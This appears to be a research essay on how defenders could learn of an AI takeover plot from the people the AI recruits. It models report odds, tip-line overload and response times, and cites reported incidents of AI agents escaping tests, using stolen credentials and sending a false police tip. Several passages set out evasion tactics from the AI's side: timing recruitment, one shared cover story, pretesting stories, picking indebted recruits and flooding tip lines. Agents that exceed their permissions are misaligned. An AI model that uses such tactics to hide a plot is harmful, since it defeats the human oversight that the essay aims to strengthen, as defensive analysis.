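The estimate for the slow plan assumes that everyone is equally likely to report, but couriers with sealed boxes are much less likely to report than people who have heard a criminal proposal. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 recruits suspect nothing and never report, while the other 100 each have a 1% chance of producing a recognised report. The average chance per recruit is still 0.1%. If the AI approaches one of those 100 each day, the chance of a report in time is 54%, as before.

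If the AI leaves all 100 until day 100, they have only a week, and the chance falls to 19%. The AI can therefore spend three months on unwitting recruits without facing more risk than in the fast plan. Defenders should worry less about a plan's total length than about how long before the point of no return the AI has to involve people likely to talk.

An AI can't always choose the order in which it recruits people. Somebody may have to fit a device before anyone else can use it, and that person is likely to be one of those who understand most. Defenders could exploit this by requiring approval several weeks in advance for access to sensitive equipment. That would force the AI to approach the insider early, although it would also slow honest work.

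### One cover story for everyone

All of these figures assume that recruits act independently, which is unlikely if the AI tells them the same thing. For example, it might tell technicians at a thousand companies that a small device is part of a confidential security audit. Whether they believe this would depend partly on things they all have in common, such as how official the paperwork looks and who answers the phone number at the bottom. If the story is convincing, the thousandth technician has no more reason to doubt it than the first, but if it contains an obvious mistake, many of them may notice.

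Suppose that nine such stories in ten are good enough that nobody reports, and that with the tenth each person has a 1% chance of producing a recognised report. The average r is still 0.1%, and the expected number of reports is still one. But the chance of any report at all is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.99^1000) ≈ 10%

which is far below the 63% for independent recruits. Nine times in ten defenders hear nothing, and the tenth time they get about ten reports.

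Under these assumptions, approaching more people can't raise the chance of a report before the point of no return above 10%, because nobody reports a good story however many people hear it. Timing also makes little difference. With no handling delay, the chance is 9% in the fast plan and 10% in the slow one, because when a bad story produces ten reports, the first usually arrives within a few days.

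The AI may also be able to test whether its story is good. Recruits with doubts often take them to the recruiter first, so the AI could try the story on 20 people, count the doubts they raise and drop the story if there are too many. Even if the story is bad, such a trial has only an 18% chance of ever producing a recognised report.

The AI could instead write a different story for each person. That would make recruits more independent and could bring the chance of a report back towards 63%. However, defenders would be more likely to dismiss reports that had little in common. If they recognised only a tenth as many reports as before, the chance of a recognised report would fall to about 10%, the same as with a single story.

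Defenders can also benefit when recruiters tell everyone the same story. Once one report has led them to realise that the audit is a cover story, a public warning describing it could make everyone who hears the warning suspicious at the same time. The SBU's announcement that it never assigns tasks through messaging apps works this way, and nobody needs to know whom the recruiters have contacted. But somebody has to see through the story first, unless defenders have guessed it in advance.

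### What secrecy costs a plot

An AI could lower r by telling each recruit less and keeping recruits apart, but this slows the work and makes mistakes more likely. Researchers who study covert groups call this the trade-off between efficiency and security. *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure* (Enders and Su, 2007) models it for terrorists, who need to communicate but become easier to infiltrate when they do. Enders and Su used the model to work out how groups under pressure would reorganise, and how this would affect the complexity and success of their attacks.

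In the delay model, secrecy lowers r but makes T later. Suppose the AI in the fast plan could halve r by dividing the work into smaller pieces. This would lower the chance of a report in time only if the plan still finished within about 16 days. If the extra coordination stretched the plan to 30 days, that chance would be 27%, compared with 19% for the less secretive one-week plan.

In *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni simulated efficient and secretive drug trafficking groups over five years, using details from a police investigation of a large group in Naples. When the police made only routine arrests of single members, about 85% of the efficient groups survived, compared with fewer than half of the secretive ones. When the police also arrested 10% of every group's members at once, 49.1% of the efficient groups and 16.5% of the secretive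 ones survived.

Secrecy did better in a second set of simulations, where efficient groups also faced earlier, larger and more frequent police operations. As the share of members arrested rose, the secretive groups gained the advantage. Manzi and Calderoni assumed that secretive groups would be less exposed to the police, so the result isn't evidence that secrecy prevents detection. Running out of money was the immediate cause of about 97% of the collapses. An AI with plenty of money that needed its recruits for only a month could tolerate far more inefficiency than a drug business that has to keep selling.

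People commonly expect bigger plots to be easier to catch. *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism* (Woo, 2016) estimated the chance that intensive electronic surveillance would stop a terrorist plot at 26% for one plotter, 70% for four and 95% for ten. These model estimates fit the formula 1 − 0.74^N almost exactly, where N is the number of plotters, as they would if each plotter independently had a 26% chance of giving the plot away.

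START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) examined 504 terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015 and found the opposite pattern. START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, counted a plot as successful if the plotters carried it out at least partly. The totals differ because some plots had incomplete records.

| Feature of the plot | Number of plots | Successful |
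|---|---|---|
| One participant | 205 | 50% |
| Two or three participants | 132 | 61% |
| Four or more participants | 138 | 73% |
| Planning of up to 21 days | 60 | 83% |
| Planning of 22–90 days | 47 | 66% |
| Planning of 91–120 days | 16 | 38% |
| Planning of more than 120 days | 139 | 60% |
| Up to two known preparatory acts | 147 | 68% |
| More than ten known preparatory acts | 81 | 23% |

The result for participants doesn't prove that additional people leak less. A plot also counted as a failure if the bomb didn't work or the plotters gave up, and a group may be better than a loner at avoiding both. START suggests another explanation, though it admits this is largely conjecture. Several people can divide the preparations, so no one person does enough to attract attention. Plotters' chances of leaking may also not be independent of one another. Woo points out that the attackers in Boston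 in 2013, at the *Charlie Hebdo* offices in Paris in 2015 and in San Bernardino later that year were pairs of close relatives, who need few messages to plan an attack.

An AI would probably gain less from an extra accomplice than a human terrorist does, because it could supply much of the planning and technical knowledge itself. Each new person could still report it. If groups in START's data succeeded mainly because they were more competent, Woo's pattern may be a better guide to an AI's recruits, though his percentages may not be.

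The figures for planning time fit the delay model better, since plots of up to three weeks succeeded most often. However, quick plots are often simple, and a takeover would hardly be simple. Its preparations would more likely resemble those of plots with more than ten known acts, most of which failed. That comparison may exaggerate the risk to the plotters, because most of the known acts come from indictments, and prosecutors have more acts to list when the police have watched a plot for months before stopping it.

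### Plans that need almost nobody

An AI that could do most of the work without people would have less need to choose between secrecy and speed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could replace the cooperation that seizing power has always required. The report is mainly about a small group of people using AI to take over a country.

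Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or expose what is happening. Their reluctance has been an important limit on power. If AI systems and robots could do the same jobs, a leader could replace these people with machines that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

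They apply the argument to building a private army, which they call "inherently slow and visible" today because it takes many people a long time, and somebody would notice and stop it. But a single AI project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and automated factories could then build the weapons without workers who might blow the whistle. An actor with a large enough lead in hacking could instead take over robots that an army already uses.

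Davidson and colleagues add that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on an AI with hidden goals, which could later seize power itself. A contributor to *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of their work, thinks a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the leader would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

Replacing people with machines would shrink the detection window. With ten recruits instead of 1,000, each still with a 0.1% chance (r) of eventually producing a recognised report, the chance of at least one such report is 1% at any time and 0.2% within a week. Raising the one-week chance to 50% would require an r of 32%. T would probably come sooner as well, because machines don't have to sleep or wait for a colleague's answer. Defenders would also lose bystanders, such as factory workers who might wonder what a part is for. Bystanders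 exposed all three of the scandals that Grimes studied.

Some people would still see the change coming, because somebody has to decide to give an army robots or let AI run a company's research. Employees may object or resign. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a president replaces officials with loyal AI systems despite a media outcry and several resignations. Such warnings come long before the coup, but they are hard to recognise because governments and companies also automate for ordinary reasons.

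In another scenario, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack into it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and can't be stopped. A thousand soldiers who might each have called a superior would then have the same false reason to stay silent, so their number would give defenders little protection.

Even before AI, small groups sometimes managed to seize power. Davidson and colleagues cite a coup by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one by ten in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups can succeed only if the rest of the army doesn't intervene, perhaps because nobody is sure what is happening until it is over. Still, these examples weaken the assumption that a plan to seize a country must involve thousands of people who could reveal it.

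### Fewer recruits who know more

The people an AI couldn't replace would probably be unusual. They might hold a key, have the authority to sign an order or understand an undocumented machine. Such people would raise r, because they generally know enough to see what a request means, and because a police officer or journalist is more likely to believe a senior engineer than an anonymous courier.

Five recruits who each have a 20% chance of producing a recognised report would give a 67% chance of a report at some point and a 19% chance of one within a week. These chances are almost the same as for 1,000 recruits with a 0.1% chance each. An AI that cut its plan from 1,000 people to five would therefore be no better hidden if each of the five were 200 times as likely to expose it.

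Research on coups also suggests that who takes part can matter more than how many do. Albrecht, a political scientist at the University of Alabama, and his co-authors found that coup attempts by senior officers are much more likely to succeed than those by lower and middle ranks. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a coup's strength comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and additional people without these contribute nothing. If AI takeovers were similar, an AI would have good reason to approach a few well-placed people, and defenders would do better to protect and listen to those people than to spread their attention evenly.

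Such recruits would also be hard to replace, so even a silent refusal could help defenders. Suppose one of the five says no and tells nobody, and the AI needs 30 days to find someone else. The point of no return moves from day 7 to day 37, which gives the other four, who already know about the plan, an extra month to change their minds. The chance of a recognised report in time rises from 19% to 48%. If the AI were instead hiring couriers from a queue of applicants, a refusal would delay it by perhaps an hour.

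However, an AI that needed only five people could spend months studying candidates and choose those with debts, grievances or sympathy for its aims. It might get r well below 20%, even though its recruits understood the plan. Seniority can also protect a secret, and frauds by executives last longer than those by ordinary employees. The AI could also wait until it had found the right people. In Capozza's model, plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, but an AI might face no such penalty for patience. Waiting would still be risky if its developer might replace it with a newer model in the meantime.

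Defenders can bring the number of recruits back up by requiring a second approval for dangerous actions. If this forced the AI to recruit ten well-informed people instead of five, each still with a 20% chance of producing a recognised report, the chance of a report within the week would rise from 19% to 35%. The second person would have to decide independently, but the volunteers in Milgram's experiments mostly did what the people beside them did. If handling a report took seven days, the chance of a report in time would be zero with either five or ten recruits.

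## From a first report to a defensive response

In the invented data centre case, handling the technician's report took eight days, which would be too long for a plan that lasts a week. Somebody had to receive the report, decide that it deserved attention, look for related reports, work out that an AI was behind the offer, get permission to act and disconnect the machines. A report can be delayed at any of these stages. The technician had the advantage of telling a manager who knew him, whereas a stranger's message to a public tip line would arrive among thousands of others.

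### Where a recruit could report today

| Channel | Who can use it | Protection from retaliation | Does it protect a stranger whom an AI hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Anyone | In the United States, punishing someone for giving police true information about a federal crime is itself a crime | Yes, but it gives no immunity for the stranger's own part |
| Platform or marketplace | Mostly its users | None specific to these reports | No |
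| AI company | Anyone, through its public contacts | Mainly for its own staff | No |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider of AI models | The EU's whistleblower directive | Unclear |
| Channels under California's SB 53 | Certain employees of AI developers, while anyone can report an incident to the state | Only those employees | No |

Even someone who has decided to contact the authorities may not know which office to choose. The FBI asks people to call 911 or the local police if someone is in imminent danger, to use its tip line for threats and federal crimes, and to report online scams and hacking to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). A technician with a strange offer from an unknown client could reasonably choose either the tip line or IC3.

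The EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports. Since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants as well as employees, if they learned of the breach through work. A courier hired by an AI could argue that the errand was work. But the courier would also need reasonable grounds to think that the report concerned a breach of the Act, and few couriers would know what the Act requires.

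SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to punish employees for raising catastrophic risks with managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but it protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. However, the law's definition of such an incident mostly requires that somebody has already been hurt, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An offer of money to open a server cabinet might meet neither condition.

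These laws deal mainly with employers who retaliate against their staff, so even broader versions would help a hired stranger less than immunity from prosecution would.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff at AI developers have the clearest legal protection, but they may still wonder whether speaking up is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides of the dispute.

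The dispute followed an incident made public in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their open letter adds that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

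OpenAI says an investigation found that the people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid anything similar. But a company has to protect some information, and an employee whom an AI had tried to recruit would normally tell the company's own security team, not an outside evaluator. The dismissals therefore seem more likely to discourage reports to outsiders than internal ones.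 Outside reports matter most when managers ignore a warning, as the FBI did with Whitehurst's letters. SB 53 might not help, since it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients.

### How many reports a tip line receives

In 2017 the FBI's central tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emailed tips with a staff of just over 160, according to *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), by the bureau's deputy director at the time. That is roughly 4,100 a day. If each member of staff worked 230 eight-hour shifts a year, they had about 12 minutes to handle each tip and write it up. The Washington Times (2024) gives a later average of 4,300 a day, while HSToday, an American homeland security magazine, gives about 3,100.

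IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. Many resemble what an AI's recruit might report. By IC3's count, people lost $362.9 million that year to employment scams and $797.9 million to criminals impersonating the government. A complaint about an odd job from a client who claimed official authority would look much like the complaints about those crimes.

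The share of useful tips can depend heavily on which line people call. In 2025, Russia's FSB judged 0.7% of calls to its central hotline operationally significant (455 of 68,785), compared with 20% of calls to its regional lines (15,233 of 77,772). These figures, from the FSB's website by way of The Moscow Times, appear in Charter 97's *Russians Handed Over 150 Thousand Denunciations Against Each Other To The FSB* (2026).

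People who call a regional office may be more likely to describe something specific nearby, and officers there may recognise the place or the person. Alternatively, regional offices may use a looser standard, or their officers may want to look busy. Calls to them rose by 88% in a year, according to The Moscow Times. If the first explanation is right, an AI company's central inbox would be a poor substitute for a local security manager who knows which cabinets matter.

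Too many calls can also stop a report from getting through at all. defencenews.sk's *Rusko* (2026) reported that the FSB said its lines were regularly overloaded. Someone who needed a week to find the courage to call may not try again after hearing an engaged tone.

### Four genuine reports among 504

Suppose a tip line receives 10,000 reports a week, of which five are genuine, meaning that an AI really did approach the sender on behalf of a harmful plan. A filter, either software or a quick reading by staff, catches 80% of the genuine reports and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. It passes four genuine reports and about 500 others:

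5 × 0.8 = 4 and 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only four of the 504 reports that reach an investigator, or 0.8%, are genuine. The filter passes 80% of genuine reports and 5% of false ones, so a report that gets through is about sixteen times more likely to be genuine, but only one in 2,000 was genuine to begin with. An investigator could work through more than a hundred reports without finding a genuine one, and might reasonably start to expect the next to be false too.

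If each of the 504 weekly reports takes an hour to check, checking them all requires about 13 full-time investigators. Ten investigators can check only 400 a week, so the backlog would grow by about 104 reports a week. After ten weeks, a new report would wait another 18 days before anyone looked at it, which is longer than the ten-day margin in the data centre case.

A stricter filter would shorten the queue but reject more genuine reports. One that passed 1% of the false reports and half of the genuine ones would leave about 102 to check, of which two or three would be genuine. Which filter is better depends partly on how many people report the same plan. If only one recruit does, the chance of rejecting the only warning is 20% with the first filter and 50% with the stricter one. If five recruits report it and the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting all five is 0.03%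 with the first filter and about 3% with the second. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a filter that treats every unusual job offer as an employment scam could reject all five.

### When an AI writes the tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields empty.

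The tip did little damage. When the police looked for it, they found it marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. But according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police did not know that an AI had written to them until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

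The police did not explain why they labeled the tip as spam, but the empty fields may have contributed. A frightened recruit might leave the same fields blank. A filter that discards anonymous messages would therefore stop some false tips but also block some of the people defenders most need to hear from. A reporting line could avoid this by giving anonymous senders a case number, so staff could ask them questions later.

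Nothing suggests that Claude was trying to disrupt a murder inquiry. An AI that wanted to bury a warning could write thousands of much more convincing tips. If it added 10,000 false reports a week to the earlier example and half of them got past the filter, the four genuine reports would be among about 5,500, and checking them all would take nearly 140 investigators. Defenders could at least tell from the sudden rise that something was wrong. A smaller number of false tips accusing an innocent contractor might do more harm, because investigators would have no reason to suspect the tips were coordinated until they had wasted days on the contractor.

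### Several reports about one account

Investigators can do much better by looking for reports that share a detail, such as an account name, a payment address or an unusual task. How much a shared detail raises the odds depends on how often it appears in genuine and false reports:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of genuine reports with the detail ÷ share of false reports with it)

Suppose three of the four genuine reports left after filtering name the same account, and 2% of the 500 false ones happen to name an account that another report also mentions. Naming an account that appears in another report is then 37.5 times as common among genuine reports as among false ones.

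| Reports in one week | Genuine | False | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| Passed by the filter | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Passed by the filter and naming a shared account | 3 | 10 | 23% |

An investigator who starts with the 13 reports in the last row could check them in under two days. After finding the account, they could also search the reports that the filter rejected and perhaps find the fifth genuine one. That works only if the tip line keeps rejected reports searchable, as the Philadelphia site evidently did.

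The 2% is a guess, and false reports could share details much more often. A legitimate company that sends 5,000 clumsy job offers might produce dozens of complaints about one account. Staff could dismiss them all after one call to the company, so they would take less time than the same number of unrelated complaints. Staff may also find no match if the AI uses a different account for each recruit, or if recruits report to different organisations that don't share their reports. A single national channel, like Ukraine's chatbot, avoids the second problem.

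### Finding out that an AI is responsible

Police can investigate a bribe without knowing that an AI is involved. But if they assume the client is human, they may arrest a go-between and close the case while the AI hires somebody else. They also would not think to call the AI's developer, who may be the only one able to stop it.

The developer can sometimes check whether its model wrote a message by searching its records for the exact wording, which gives recruits another reason to save what they receive. That search fails if the AI is running on someone else's computers, as a stolen or freely downloadable model could. A developer may also be reluctant to search after only one complaint, because it would have to look through customers' conversations.

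Even when the records exist, somebody has to look at them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company did not start reviewing the test records until 23 July. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anybody had noticed unusual network traffic before then and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking it.

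If a developer used its own AI to search those records or sort incoming reports, that AI might be handling a complaint about itself. Another company's model would be safer, and a person could regularly check a sample of what either model rejected.

### How sure defenders need to be

A simple rule is to act when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If p is the chance that a report is genuine, L the loss that acting would prevent and C the cost of acting, defenders should act when

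p × L > C, or p > C / L

At a probability of 0.8%, an action is worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent is more than about 126 times the loss it would cause. At 23%, just over four times is enough. Locking one server cabinet for a day easily meets the first threshold, but shutting down a service that millions of people use might not.

The rule gives poor guidance if defenders treat a takeover as a nearly infinite loss, because any odd message would justify shutting everything down. With about 125 false alarms for each genuine one, people would soon stop obeying shutdown orders. Defenders can avoid most of this problem by starting with steps that are easy to take and easy to undo, then doing more as the evidence improves. Forwarding a report to someone who can check it is among the easiest.

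### A call that the FBI closed

On 14 February 2018 Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at his former school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two tips about him. In September 2017 a man in Mississippi reported a YouTube comment in which someone using Cruz's name said he was going to be a school shooter. Bowdich told the Senate that agents interviewed the man but thought they could not identify the commenter, and closed the inquiry on 11 October.

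On 5 January a friend of the Cruz family called the FBI's tip line. She named Cruz and said that he had bought weapons and wanted to kill people, and that she feared he might shoot up a school. She had also contacted the local police. The operator searched the FBI's files, found the closed inquiry and consulted a supervisor. They closed the new tip too, without sending it to a field office. The attack came 40 days after the call.

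The FBI received the report and connected it to the earlier one, and the caller had supplied the identity that the agents in Mississippi had lacked. The process failed when the FBI decided not to pass the information on, which was all it needed to do. Under the FBI's existing rules, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami office, according to the statement in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*. Closing the earlier inquiry may have made the new call look less serious, although Bowdich gave no reason for the decision.

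MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018) reported that the county sheriff's office had also received more than 20 calls about Cruz over several years. The FBI later doubled the number of supervising agents who review tips taken by other staff. Bowdich said that nobody can know whether an investigation would have prevented the attack. But the 40 days between the tip and the attack would have been enough time to visit Cruz, and the tip was about as clear a warning as a tip line is likely to get.

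### The letter to Lord Monteagle

In 1605 a much vaguer warning helped stop the Gunpowder Plot, in which a group of Catholics planned to blow up the English Parliament and King James I. On 26 October Lord Monteagle, a Catholic nobleman, received an unsigned letter advising him to stay away from the opening of Parliament on 5 November because those present would "receive a terrible blow". The letter named no plotter and did not mention gunpowder.

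The National Archives' *How the Gunpowder Treason was discovered* reproduces an account by Levinus Muncke, secretary to Robert Cecil, the king's chief minister. Monteagle took the letter straight to Cecil, who was about to have supper with several other ministers. They guessed that someone might attack Parliament and agreed to inspect the rooms around it, but not until just before the session. Their reasons for waiting were that they had only one warning and did not want to alert the plotters.

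On the afternoon of 4 November the Lord Chamberlain looked into a cellar under the House of Lords and saw a large pile of firewood and coal. A man there said it belonged to Thomas Percy, whom Monteagle knew well. The name made Monteagle more suspicious, and the king ordered a full search that evening. At about 11 p.m. the searchers found the gunpowder and arrested the man, Guy Fawkes.

The letter came ten days before the planned explosion, but handling it took nine of those days. In the formula, W was less than a day. If the king's search party had also settled for a glance at the firewood, the warning might not have prevented the explosion.

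The delay was also risky because the conspirators had begun to suspect a leak. On 1 and 2 November, two of them accused a third, Francis Tresham, of being an informer, according to UK Parliament's *October 1605-1606*. The conspirators met the next day and decided to carry on. Their plan would only work on the day the king was in the building, but an AI that suspected a leak might be able to finish early or switch to another plan.

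Nobody knows who wrote the letter, but the most likely author is Tresham, Monteagle's brother-in-law. If he wrote it, he gave the warning 12 days after joining the plot on 14 October, and he did so to protect a relative. UK Parliament's *Parliament receives a tip-off* mentions a theory that the letter came from the government, perhaps from Cecil himself, to make the plot's discovery more spectacular. If so, it was not a warning from a recruit. Muncke also worked for Cecil and had good reason to make his employer look careful.

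Assuming the letter was real, its main advantage over the Parkland call was who received it. Monteagle could interrupt the chief minister before supper, and the people at the table could order a search themselves. The FBI's operator was handling one of thousands of calls and needed a supervisor to assess it and another office to follow it up. An AI developer could copy Monteagle's direct access by letting whoever takes a serious report call, at any hour, a named person with the authority to pause a model.

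### What defenders could do in hours, days and weeks

Within hours, defenders can limit the immediate danger without understanding the whole plan. They can save the recruit's messages, suspend one person's access, stop a payment or guard a room. A developer that controls the computers can also stop the model. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of its first alert in July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began.

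Over the following days, defenders can look for other people the same client approached, change passwords the AI may have learned and warn other companies. A public warning about the cover story would reach more recruits, but it would also reveal to the AI what defenders know.

Confirming that the threat is gone usually takes weeks. Investigators have to look for copies of the AI on other machines, trace money and equipment, and decide whether anyone can safely run the model again. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to the letter published by Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, more than three weeks after the incident became public.

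Waiting is riskier for defenders facing an AI than it was for Cecil, who waited so that he could watch the plotters and catch all of them. He knew when Parliament would open, but defenders would not know when the AI's plan would pass the point of no return. If the plan had a 5% chance of passing that point each day, waiting nine days would give it a 37% chance of succeeding before anyone acted. If the plan depends on the recruit alone, as in the Tesla case, defenders have time to keep the AI talking. If other recruits might already be at work, defenders should cut off access at once, even though the AI will notice.
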